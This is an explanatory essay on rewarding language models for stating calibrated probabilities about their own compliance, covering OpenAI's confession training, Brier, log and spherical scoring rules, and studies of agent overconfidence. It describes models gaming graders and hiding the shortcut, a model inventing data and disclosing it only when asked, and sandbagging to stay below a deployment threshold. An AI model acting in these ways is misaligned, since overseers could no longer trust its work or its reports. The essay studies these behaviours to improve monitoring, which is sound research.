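# Scoring rules for training language models to report their own compliance as a probability

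## Confessions and the case for a probability instead of a yes or no

A confession is a second output in which a language model reports whether its main answer complied with the instructions and policies that applied to it. The developer requests it after the main answer. OpenAI published a method for training confessions in December 2025. Models trained this way mostly give a yes-or-no verdict on each instruction. A variant would ask the model for a probability instead and reward it using a strictly proper scoring rule, under which the expected reward is highest only when the model reports its true belief. For example, a model that believes there is a 70% chance its answer complied would do best by reporting 70%.

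Developers shape much of a model's behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a grader (a program or another model) gives it a numerical reward, and training then updates the model's parameters to make highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. But graders check only part of what the developer wants. If a task asks for a function and the grader runs a few tests, a function that passes those tests without doing its job earns the full reward, and a note admitting the failure can only lower that reward. Training can therefore teach the model both to take the shortcut and not to disclose it.

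In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents involving its own models, including cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, as Constantin (2026) reported in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*. Li (2026) describes one of these cases in *When AI Starts to "Lie"*, a report in Chinese. A model could not find the figures it needed, so it invented plausible historical values and disclosed this only when someone asked directly, which confession training makes routine.

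### OpenAI's confession training

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a procedure that starts after the model has answered the user. A system message (an instruction from the model's operator) asks the model to report on that answer. The report lists all the explicit and implicit instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have satisfied, analyses whether it satisfied each one, and then lists uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the report on the completeness of the list of requirements, the accuracy of the analysis and the coverage of the uncertainties.

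The confession's reward updates only the confession and never changes the main answer's reward. This rule, called reward separation, removes the motive to cover up. Suppose a model cheats on a coding test and gets a reward of 1 for its answer, and an honest confession earns at most 1. If the model lost its first reward by admitting the cheat, an honest confession could at best match a cover-up. Under reward separation, the model keeps the first reward whatever it confesses, so only the confession's own score matters. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained. They expect honest confessions to score better because admitting a known violation, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a false account that gets past the grader. Confession training doesn't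 improve the answer itself, so OpenAI presents confessions as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, in this way. It then tested the model on datasets that differed from the training data and that its researchers had chosen to provoke hacking, scheming, hallucination and failures to follow instructions. Averaged over these evaluations, the probability that the model failed to comply and then did not confess was 4.4%.

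OpenAI's wording makes the 4.4% figure a share of all cases, so the fraction of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model violated its instructions. The model would have failed to confess 11% of its violations if it had broken its instructions in 40% of cases, but 44% if it had broken them in only 10%. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data, although confessions did become more accurate even under a weak grader that the model had learned to fool in its main answers.

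According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise that it had made a mistake. When the instructions are ambiguous, a yes-or-no format forces the model to guess. When the model does not realise its mistake, a probability may help, but only if the model has some doubt to express.

### What a verdict loses

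Suppose a user gives an ambiguous instruction, asking for a "short" summary of a contract, and the model writes 220 words. Perhaps six careful readers in ten would accept that as short. The model's best verdict is then "complied", the same verdict it would give on a date format it had certainly got right. A reviewer who has time to open only one answer in twenty cannot tell from these verdicts which of the two to check.

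Yes-or-no verdicts on the parts of an answer also leave out the probabilities needed to work out how likely the whole answer is to comply. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter from a famous chef, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. Before answering, the model reasons, "We should approximate but may not be exact", and the letter has "(12)" or "(18)" printed after each sentence, whatever the real count. The confession correctly marks the constraint as violated. But suppose a more careful model had a 95% chance of getting each sentence right in a twenty-sentence letter. "Complied" would be the best guess for each sentence, and the twenty verdicts together would suggest that the whole letter complies. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.95 to the twentieth power, about 36%.

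A verdict also depends on the rewards the developer sets. If a correct "complied" and a correct "did not comply" earn the same reward, and a wrong verdict earns nothing, the model maximises its expected reward by giving "complied" whenever c, the probability it assigns to its answer having complied, is above 0.5. If a correct "did not comply" earns three times as much as a correct "complied", the cutoff rises to 0.75. In both cases the reader learns only whether c was above or below the cutoff.

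Unequal rewards can harm training. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two code models to judge whether a given program was correct or buggy. Answering "correct" brought a fixed reward without any check, while answering "buggy" brought a reward only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. When attempting to find such an input brought, on average, three times the fixed reward, the trained models recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to updates on buggy programs also affecting how the models judge correct ones. The models judged programs they were given, so the result does not show how well a model can judge its own work.

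There is some evidence that a model's stated confidence can be informative even when its yes-or-no answer is not. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) covers eight models that had to report whether an experimenter had interfered with their internal computation. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered "no change" on all 94 scorable trials with an intervention and all 96 without one, so its answers could not distinguish the two groups. But comparing its confidence in a random pair of trials, one from each group, correctly identified the one with the intervention about 65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The signal is modest, only one other model showed anything similar, and detecting an intervention is a different task from judging compliance.

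OpenAI's format lets the model express doubt. The third part of the report is for uncertainty, and the full format also includes an overall grade from 1 to 7, with 4 or more counting as a pass. But a grade of 5 doesn't correspond to a stated probability, so nobody can check whether responses graded 5 comply as often as they should. Doubt expressed in words has the same problem. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later, improved training run, using cases in which the model had misbehaved. After training, the model more often named the objective it had failed and less often said it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. That is progress in cases where the misbehaviour had occurred, but it doesn't show how much doubt was warranted. One could test that if the model gave a probability, such as 0.4 or 0.8, instead of saying "unsure".

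A probability alone doesn't show why the model is uncertain. An estimate of 0.5 may mean that the instruction has two reasonable readings, or that the instruction is clear but the model could not count the words. The first problem calls for a clearer instruction, and the second for a word counter. This is a good reason to keep the written analysis next to the probability.

### Calibration and discrimination

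A compliance estimate is the model's stated probability that its answer complied with a given instruction or policy. We call this stated probability r and the model's actual belief c, and y is 1 if the answer complied and 0 if it did not. A scoring rule assigns a score to r once y is known. If the rule is strictly proper, the model's expected score, given its belief, is highest only when r = c.

A model can honestly report an inaccurate estimate of its own compliance. Its estimates can be good or bad in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 answers it rates 70% likely to comply will comply. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate answers that complied from answers that did not. It is perfect if every compliant answer gets a higher estimate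 than every violation, even if all the estimates are far too low.

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort estimates into bins of similar value, often ten, and find the gap in each bin between the average estimate and the share of answers that complied. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. They usually measure discrimination with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen compliant answer has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen violation, with ties counting half. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) applies both measures to AI agents' stated probabilities that a task is feasible, collected through a separate question whose answer doesn't affect what the agent does.

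The table compares three imaginary models. Each gives 100 answers, of which 80 comply.

| Estimates | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 for the 80 compliant answers, 0.50 for the 20 violations | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 for 80 answers (76 comply), 0.20 for the other 20 (4 comply) | 0 | 0.875 |

The model in the top row reports its average compliance rate for every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reviewer choose which answers to check. The model in the middle row ranks its answers perfectly, but it gives 80 compliant answers a probability of 0.60, which would lead a reader to expect 32 violations among them. The bottom row is closer to what a developer would want. Its probabilities are calibrated, and a reviewer who opens only the 20 answers rated 0.20 finds 16 of the 20 violations.

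### Estimates after the answer and forecasts before it

A model estimates its compliance after writing the answer, when the text is fixed. The remaining uncertainty is about how the instruction applies to that text and whether the model has read it correctly. A forecast made before the answer must also account for uncertainty about what the model will write.

A model that gets three in ten letters like the chef's right could forecast 0.3 before writing each one and be perfectly calibrated. After writing a letter, it can count the words and report a probability close to 0 or 1. These later estimates can be just as well calibrated, and they also separate the letters it got right from those it got wrong. The incentives differ too, because a model that forecasts before writing can then write an answer that helps its forecast come true.

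Confidence given in the same response as the answer falls somewhere in between. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) separates it from confidence given afterward. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answer trivia questions and state a confidence in one response. In reply to a second request, they then give the probability that the fixed answer is true.

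Evidence about how well models predict their own conduct does not automatically apply to confessions. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models asked to predict their conduct from an abstract description of a situation did badly, with correlations between +0.04 and +0.22, but a model writing a confession has the actual answer in front of it. Barak and colleagues point out that the confessing model also shares its parameters with the model that answered and can draw on the internal activations behind the answer, though they leave open how much this improves confessions.

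### How much of this anyone has tried

The parts of this approach have all had some testing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses proper scoring rules to train the confidence that models state in their answers. *Spilling the Beans* fine-tunes models on examples in which they make factual mistakes and admit them when asked. This training generalized to hidden objectives, which questioning detected with an F1 score of 0.98 (1 is perfect) in the trained models, compared with 0 in the original model. The models made these admissions without giving probabilities. Theoretical work also covers scored probabilities that have consequences. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), the report also determines whether an agent gets approval, and in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), it determines how much autonomy an agent has.

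As of early December 2026, no published training run appears to have used a strictly proper scoring rule to reward a model's report on its own compliance. The closest is probably *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), which trained an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B to state, at each step of a task, the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. On recorded attempts in two text-based game environments and a simulated web shop, the AUROC rose from between 0.46 and 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.85. A predictor given only the step number and the length of the output did as well or better in the two game environments, but the trained confidence still scored between 0.63 and 0.81 after the effects of those two factors were removed. When Hathidara trained the agent live in one of the games, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 and task success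 did not fall.

This gives some support to the idea that a scoring rule can teach a model to state useful probabilities about its own performance. But these were forecasts made before and during the task, and they concerned success, which the simulated environment records automatically. OpenAI's confession training didn't need definitive labels of compliance, because its reward model could grade the evidence offered in the report. A scoring rule needs such a label, y, for every estimate it scores, and for an instruction like "keep it short" someone has to decide the value of y.

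## How a proper scoring rule pays for an honest estimate

If we assume for now that someone has determined y for every answer, the developer still has to decide how many points each report earns. The two most obvious choices fail.

### Two rewards that fail

The simplest reward gives 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, with the cutoff of 0.5 described earlier. Suppose the model correctly estimates c at 0.7 for each of 100 answers. It will output "complied" 100 times, earn about 70 points and report none of the roughly 30 violations. Marking some answers "did not comply" at random would lower its expected score. If it marked 30 that way, it could expect 9 points from those and 49 from the other 70, or 58 in all. The missed violations don't reflect dishonesty, because the model estimates that each answer probably complied.

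Asking a model for a probability doesn't help if the reward favors a dishonest report. For example, suppose the reward is the probability the model gave to what happened, so that it gets r if the answer complied and 1 − r if it did not. If the model believes the answer complied with probability c, its expected reward is cr + (1 − c)(1 − r), or (1 − c) + (2c − 1)r. This is a straight line in r, so the best report is 1 if c is above 0.5 and 0 if c is below. At c = 0.7, an honest report gets 0.58 on average and a report of 1 gets 0.70. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) makes the same point with a weather forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Her expected reward is 0.54 if she reports those probabilities and 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun.

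Penalizing the model by |r − y| is the same rule with every reward lowered by 1, so it fails in the same way. A developer who used it would ask for probabilities but get yes-or-no verdicts, written as 1s and 0s.

### Strict properness and the Brier score

Let S(r, y) be the score for reporting r when the outcome is y. If a model has belief c that y = 1, its expected score is c·S(r, 1) + (1 − c)·S(r, 0). A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every c, only r = c maximizes this expected score, and merely proper if other reports can tie with r = c. A rule that always gives the same score is merely proper. So is a reward for correct verdicts that treats any r above 0.5 as "complied", because a model with c = 0.7 has the same expected score whether it reports 0.51, 0.7 or 1.

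The first strictly proper rule came from weather forecasting. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, in 1950, and McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956. Brier's rule squares the gap: S(r, y) = −(r − y)². The expected score is

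−c(1 − r)² − (1 − c)r².

Multiplying out gives −c + 2cr − r², and completing the square turns this into

−(r − c)² − c(1 − c).

The report appears only in the first term, which is zero when r = c and negative otherwise. The second term reflects the model's own uncertainty, and no report can change it. With c = 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of −0.21. A report of 1 adds a penalty of 0.09, for a score of −0.30, while a cautious report of 0.5 scores −0.25.

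These scores are averages, and individual answers can score quite differently. The honest report scores −0.09 if the answer complied and −0.49 if it did not. The report of 1 scores 0 if the answer complied and −1 if it did not. The exaggerating model therefore scores higher on 70% of its answers and lower on the rest.

A developer can multiply a proper score by any positive number, or add a constant, without changing the best report. For instance, adding 1 to the Brier score puts it between 0 and 1. Skill scores, which meteorologists often use, are a less safe adjustment. They divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For skill scores based on the Brier score,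 though, the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### The log and spherical scores

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened: ln r if the answer complied and ln(1 − r) if it did not. If the answer complies with probability c, the expected score is c ln r + (1 − c) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r is c/r − (1 − c)/(1 − r), which is positive below r = c and negative above it, so the expected score is highest when the model reports c. With c = 0.7, the expected score is −0.611 for an honest report of 0.7 and −0.765 for a report of 0.9. For a report of 1 it is minus infinity, because that report gives zero probability to noncompliance, which has a 30% chance of happening.

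The spherical score corrects the linear rule that failed above by dividing its score by √(r² + (1 − r)²). The result is r/√(r² + (1 − r)²) if the answer complied and (1 − r)/√(r² + (1 − r)²) if it did not. The report can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to (r, 1 − r), and the belief as an arrow from the origin to (c, 1 − c). The linear rule favors longer report arrows, and the longest are those where r is 0 or 1. Dividing by the arrow's length removes that advantage, so only direction matters, and the expected score is highest when the report points in the same direction as the belief. At c = 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.762, against 0.70 for a report of 1.

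### The convex function behind every proper score

All three rules are built the same way. Let G(c) be an honest model's expected score when its belief is c. For the Brier score, G(c) = −c(1 − c), a bowl-shaped curve that equals 0 at c = 0 and c = 1 and −0.25 at c = 0.5.

The expected score of a fixed report, say r = 0.7, is a straight line in the model's belief c, running from S(0.7, 0) = −0.49 at c = 0 to S(0.7, 1) = −0.09 at c = 1. The line meets G at c = 0.7, where the report is honest. It must lie below G everywhere else, or a model with some other belief would score at least as well on average by reporting 0.7 as by reporting honestly. The line is therefore tangent to G. The same holds for every report, so G must be strictly convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere.

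The construction also runs the other way. Draw any strictly convex curve G, take the tangent at the reported r, and read off its height at the two ends:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r).

The result is a strictly proper score, and choosing a scoring rule means choosing a curve. Savage published this representation in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery prove a version that covers forecasts of almost any quantity.

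| Rule | Score if it complied | Score if it did not | G(c) | Curvature G″(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | −(1 − r)² | −r² | −c(1 − c) | 2 |
| Log | ln r | ln(1 − r) | c ln c + (1 − c) ln(1 − c) | 1/(c(1 − c)) |
| Spherical | r/√(r² + (1 − r)²) | (1 − r)/√(r² + (1 − r)²) | √(c² + (1 − c)²) | (c² + (1 − c)²)^(−3/2) |

The expected loss from reporting r when the model's estimate is c is the vertical distance at c between G and its tangent at r, called a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score, this distance is (r − c)². For small misreports under any smooth rule, it is roughly ½G″(c)(r − c)², so the curvature of G determines how large the penalty is for a given exaggeration and where on the scale it is largest. Neyman points out that the same distance also measures the loss from an honest mistake. If the true chance is c, a model that reports r has the same expected loss whether its own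 estimate was r or c.

Schervish showed in 1989 that the curvature G″ can be read as the weight a proper score puts on each of a set of bets. There is one bet for every cutoff t between 0 and 1, and it wins 1 − t if the answer complied and loses t if it did not. A model should therefore accept the bet when c is above t, and reporting r amounts to accepting every bet with a cutoff below r. If every bet has a weight of 2, the total is 2ry − r², which differs from the Brier score only by a term that the report cannot affect. Other proper scores weight the bets differently. A reward for verdicts puts all its weight on a single cutoff, so it reveals only whether c is above or below that cutoff.

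For all three rules, G is also highest at c = 0 and c = 1, so a model that controls the conduct it forecasts can score higher by making that conduct more predictable.

### Choosing a rule for rare violations

A model that follows its instructions 99 times in 100 will have most of its beliefs near 1, where the rules penalize exaggeration very differently. Suppose c = 0.99 and the model reports 0.999. A reader of 10,000 such reports would expect 10 violations and get 100. Under the Brier score, the exaggeration lowers the model's expected score by 0.009², or 0.000081, per answer. That adds up to 0.81 points over all 10,000 answers, less than the model loses for reporting certain compliance on a single answer that violates its instructions. Under the log score, the reduction is about 0.014 per answer, or 141 points in total.

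The comparison isn't quite fair, because log scores are larger to begin with and a developer can rescale either rule. The last column of the next table removes the effect of scale by dividing the penalty for a mid-range exaggeration by the penalty for the one near the top.

| Rule | Believes 0.7, reports 0.9 | Believes 0.99, reports 0.999 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.154 | 0.0141 | 11 |
| Brier | 0.040 | 0.000081 | 490 |
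| Spherical | 0.033 | 0.000041 | 800 |

The Brier and log scores can disagree about which of two models is better. Suppose two models both comply 99% of the time, but the first always reports 0.999 and the second always reports 0.97. The first does better under the Brier score, with an excess loss of 0.000081 against 0.0004. The second does better under the log score, with an excess loss of 0.0092 against 0.0141. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements between imperfect forecasters persist even with unlimited data. The log score's ranking seems better for monitoring, because the first model's reports would lead a reader to expect only a tenth of the true number of violations, while the second's would lead them to expect three times the true number.

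The log score is this sensitive because it has no lower bound, which also causes problems in training. A model that reports "100%" and turns out to be wrong scores minus infinity, which no training procedure can use. Even a finite penalty can dominate the total. At r = 0.9999, a model loses 9.2 points for a violation, as much as an honest model with c = 0.99 expects to lose over about 160 answers. If the violation was really a labelling mistake, the model loses those points even though its report was right.

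The usual fix is to limit reports to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99, which caps the loss at 4.6. But beliefs of 0.99 and 0.9999 then lead to the same report, so the developer loses part of the log score's advantage, which was that it distinguishes between such beliefs.

An unbounded score is also dangerous when a developer adds it to a reward for the answer itself. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which trains models on correctness plus a Brier term, proves that this sum favours the answer most likely to be right, and warns that the log score has no such guarantee. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p honestly, the expected reward is p + G(p). With the Brier score this is p², which rises with p. With the log score it is −0.19 at p = 0.5, but 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong and reported with a confidence of 0. The model would therefore expect a higher reward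 for a deliberately wrong answer than for any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Reward separation keeps this incentive out of confession training.

A developer can design a scoring rule instead of using one of the three standard ones. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Buja and colleagues argued in 2005 that a score for a yes-or-no event should reflect the relative seriousness of different errors. If reviewers open every answer with an estimate below 0.95, the errors that matter most are those that move an estimate across 0.95. A curve with extra curvature around 0.95, some curvature everywhere else and finite slopes at both ends would give a bounded, strictly proper score that is sensitive to errors near that threshold.

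### Paying the model to recheck its answer

So far c has been fixed, but a model can often improve its belief by rereading the instruction, counting the words or running the code again. A strictly proper score makes it report whatever it believes afterwards. Whether it checks at all depends on how much the check would raise its expected score.

Before a check, the model's expected score is G(c). The check moves its belief to one of several new values, which average out to c, and the expected score becomes the average of G over those values. Because G is convex, that average is at least as high as G(c). *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) uses this gap to measure the value of information to the forecaster. The gap grows with the curvature of G over the range that the belief might cover. Under the Brier score, a check that settles the question completely raises the expected score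 by c(1 − c), which is 0.25 at c = 0.5, 0.09 at c = 0.9 and 0.0099 at c = 0.99. If the extra reasoning carries a penalty equivalent to 0.02 points, a model that maximizes its expected score after the penalty will check when c is 0.9 but not when it is 0.99.

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) derives the rule that gives the strongest reason to make a single check when every score must lie between 0 and 1. The best G is V-shaped, with its tip at the forecaster's belief before checking. All the curvature is at that point, so the rule rewards any movement away from it as much as the limits allow.

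Suppose the model's belief before checking that its answer complied is 0.8. One version of the best rule, which is V-shaped, gives a score of 1 for reporting below 0.8 when the answer did not comply, 0.25 for reporting above 0.8 when it did, and 0 otherwise. This is the yes-or-no verdict again, with a correct "did not comply" scoring four times as much as a correct "complied". A check that settles the question raises the expected score by 0.20 under this rule and by 0.16 under the Brier score. The difference is larger for weaker checks. If checking would move the belief to 0.9 two times in three and to 0.6 otherwise, the expected gain is 0.083 under the V-shaped rule and only 0.02 under the Brier score. Li and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the Brier score offers a gain of only g² when the best rule offers g. They also show that no other rule chosen without knowing the prior belief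 can guarantee more than 32 times that.

For compliance estimates the V-shape has two serious weaknesses. It isn't strictly proper, because all reports on the same side of the tip get the same score for a given outcome. Li and colleagues note that bending the two arms slightly makes it strictly proper and barely weakens the incentive for effort, but the reward for precision is then slight as well. The tip also has to sit at the model's first impression, which differs from answer to answer and which the developer doesn't know. With the tip at 0.8, a check that moves the belief from 0.95 to either 0.9 or 1 doesn't raise the expected score. Under the Brier score, every check that changes the belief does, which is a good reason to prefer it when first impressions vary.

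The theorem also limits how much any bounded rule can reward checking when violations are rare. If the belief before checking is 0.99, a perfect check raises the expected score by 0.01 under the best possible rule, hardly more than the 0.0099 under the Brier score. Changing the shape of the score can't fix this, so the developer would have to scale up the whole reward, make checking take less effort, or train on more cases in which violations are common.

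Some checks are better described as a series of small ones. When an instruction is ambiguous, as with the "short" summary, the model might imagine one reader after another and ask whether each would accept the text. A model that Neyman developed with Noarov and Weinberg fits this case well. A forecaster must estimate how likely a coin is to land heads and may flip it as often as it likes beforehand, at a cost k per flip. When k is small, the forecaster stops after about

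√(p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2k))

flips, where p is the coin's true chance of heads. Under the Brier score this number shrinks toward the ends of the scale, and at p = 0.99 the forecaster flips only a fifth as often as at p = 0.5. Under the log score the factor p(1 − p) cancels, so the forecaster takes the same number of flips whatever p is.

Which rule gives the most accurate estimates depends on how the developer weighs large errors against small ones. Neyman and his co-authors put the rules on a common scale and compared them by the average of the error raised to some power, where a higher power gives large errors more weight. For the plain error or its square, the best of the familiar rules penalizes confident mistakes more harshly than the log score. The log score is close to optimal for the fourth power, the Brier score for the sixteenth and the spherical score for the 128th. Chen and Yu also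 find the log score optimal for coin-flip evidence. They limit the honest forecaster's expected score, a condition the log score can meet, whereas Li and colleagues limit every individual score. For a broader class of evidence that changes the belief less and less, Chen and Yu find the quadratic rule optimal. These theorems assume an ideal forecaster that weighs expected points against effort, so they show what the rules reward but not how strongly a language model would respond in training.

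When a confession covers many requirements, averaging the scores for the separate estimates can leave the model very little reason to check its answer. Suppose an answer has twenty requirements with an even chance of compliance on each, and a careful reread has a one-in-twenty chance of settling any given one. If the developer uses the best single-item scoring rule and averages the twenty scores, the reread raises the expected score by 0.025. If the model may instead choose, after rereading, the one requirement on which it is scored, the reread raises the expected score by 0.32, because there is a 64% chance that it settles at least one of them. Li and colleagues show that a rule of this kind is optimal when the possible beliefs are spread symmetrically, and within a factor of eight of the optimum in general. They designed it for peer grading, where the aim is to make students read carefully.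 It suits confessions less well, because the developer wants all twenty estimates and the rule rewards only one. Combining the two rules would keep some reward on every estimate.

### Honest estimates can still be wrong

The average score over many answers depends on both calibration and discrimination. For the Brier score, with estimates grouped by value, it equals

−(uncertainty) − (miscalibration) + (discrimination).

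Uncertainty is the overall compliance rate times the overall violation rate. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each estimate and the compliance rate among answers given that estimate. Discrimination, in this formula, is the average squared gap between those rates and the overall compliance rate. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general version, which splits any proper score the same way.

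The three imaginary models from the discussion of calibration each complied on 80 answers out of 100, so their uncertainty term is 0.16.

| Estimates | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for every answer | 0 | 0 | −0.160 |
| 0.60 for the 80 compliant answers, 0.50 for the 20 violations | 0.178 | 0.160 | −0.178 |
| 0.95 for 80 answers (76 comply), 0.20 for the other 20 (4 comply) | 0 | 0.090 | −0.070 |

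The model in the middle row separates violations from compliant answers perfectly but still scores worse than the one that always reports 0.80. A developer who looked only at the average score would discard the more useful model, even though changing its estimates of 0.60 to 1 and 0.50 to 0 would bring its score to 0. It therefore makes sense to track the score's components separately during training.

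Strict properness guarantees none of these results, even for a model that only maximizes its score. Suppose such a model estimates that each of its answers has a 95% chance of complying, when the true rate is 80%. It will report 0.95 and average −0.1825, because any other report has a lower expected score under its own estimate. Training on real outcomes can correct this error, since reports nearer to 0.80 score higher. But if the model has no information about which of its answers are violations, its best possible average score is −0.16, from reporting 0.80 for all of them.

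## What models know about their own compliance

A compliance estimate is useful only if it beats a constant report of the model's average compliance rate, which requires the model to tell its compliant answers from its violations. Some researchers have tested this ability by asking models about finished work, as in a confession, and others by asking models to predict what they will do. The results are mostly discouraging, especially for predictions, but few of the experiments closely resemble a confession.

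### Agents reviewing finished work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands over many steps. They had three frontier models of the time write patches for the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems that usually need changes to several files. A second agent using the same model then read the task, explored the patched code and stated a probability that the patch was correct. It could read files but not run the tests used to judge the patch.

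| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate | AUROC | Average Brier score | Score for always reporting the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | −0.40 | −0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | −0.65 | −0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | −0.36 | −0.20 |

All three models scored worse than a reviewer that reported 50% for every patch, which would get −0.25. They were also barely better than chance at telling working patches from failed ones. Their mistakes were mostly overestimates. Across all the models and methods that Kaddour and colleagues tried, 62% of the estimates for failed patches were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for working patches were below 0.3.

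Favoritism toward their own work can't be the main reason models' estimates are too high. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, the estimates were too high in every pairing of rater and author. GPT rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

The instructions to the reviewer made more difference. When Kaddour and colleagues told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, a patch that turned out to fail added a missing field to the list of data that a library website fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, because it found that a later function would drop the field from the output.

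The bug hunt, though, lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount on working patches (0.11) as on failed ones (0.12), so it didn't make GPT better at telling the two apart. Claude's estimates fell by 0.16 on failed patches and 0.08 on working ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57. With only 100 tasks, neither improvement was statistically significant.

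The reviewer in this experiment was a fresh copy of the model that saw the patch but had no record of writing it. A confessing model can see the whole transcript, including any point at which it gave up on the proper solution. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested a situation closer to this. They ran ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software problems, and asked each model for its probability of success after every tool call and again after it submitted its solution.

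All ten models were overconfident. The final estimate discriminated significantly better than the estimate after the first step in only four of them. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and their AUROC rose early and then fell below its starting value. Several of them recovered significantly when Barkan and colleagues asked them to reflect on what they had submitted. This reflection is the closest thing to a confession in either study, and the recovery suggests that reviewing completed work can help a model whose estimates got worse during the task.

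Both studies concern success, which is often harder to judge than compliance. Whether a patch works depends on how the code behaves when it runs, while the transcript usually shows whether the agent edited a forbidden file. A confession may include both kinds of requirement, and poor estimates of success don't imply poor estimates of compliance.

### Judging whether an answer followed its instructions

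In *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure uncertainty about compliance itself. They tested six methods on four models with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. One method uses the model's stated confidence, and another uses P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is right. Three more use the probabilities of the words in the answer. The last is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

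IFEval was poorly suited to this purpose. Answers that broke an instruction tended to be longer, so a method could look good by tracking length. Uncertainty about the quality of the content was also mixed with uncertainty about whether the answer followed the instruction. Heo and colleagues therefore built more controlled tests. All the methods had difficulty with these, particularly with subtle errors. Internal activations gave a somewhat better signal, but Heo and colleagues judged even that inadequate for more complex cases.

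OpenAI's confession experiments had better results for at least one kind of instruction. Barak and colleagues report that in the word-count experiment that produced the chef's letter, confessions eventually became nearly 100% accurate despite the weak grader. The model could check its finished text against the instruction, and the judge could easily verify a specific admission. Neither can so easily check whether a response is tactful or avoids unnecessary detail.

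Having models report a probability would not catch every missed confession that OpenAI traced to confusion, because a model that has confidently misread an instruction will honestly report a high probability of compliance, such as 0.95.

Barak and colleagues' finding that training moved confessions from "unsure" to a named failure comes from a comparison in which a separate judge model sorted each confession into one of five categories:

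- It named an objective that the model had failed because of the bad behavior.
- It mentioned the behavior without counting it as a failure.
- It was unsure whether the behavior had occurred.
- It didn't mention the behavior.
- It denied the behavior.

When the model had not misbehaved, training changed little. Both before and after training, most confessions correctly denied the behavior or did not mention it.

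The absence of false admissions suggests that the reports really improved, because a model that had only become more willing to admit things should have made more false admissions too. But it doesn't show that the model learned anything new about its conduct. If the model answered "unsure" mostly when it had misbehaved, it already had the information, and training taught it to state it plainly.

Lowering the reported probability of compliance from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the Brier score from −0.25 to −0.01 if the answer broke its instructions. If the answer was ambiguous but did comply, the same change lowers the score from −0.25 to −0.81. Whether the lower reports improve the average score therefore depends on how often the answers that used to get 0.5 had broken their instructions.

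One evaluation tested for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling the model that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, fewer confessions counted as full admissions, but most of those that fell short were borderline. In these cases, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit. Models may thus report what they did more reliably than why they did it, which would make their compliance estimates more trustworthy for instructions about actions than for instructions about motives.

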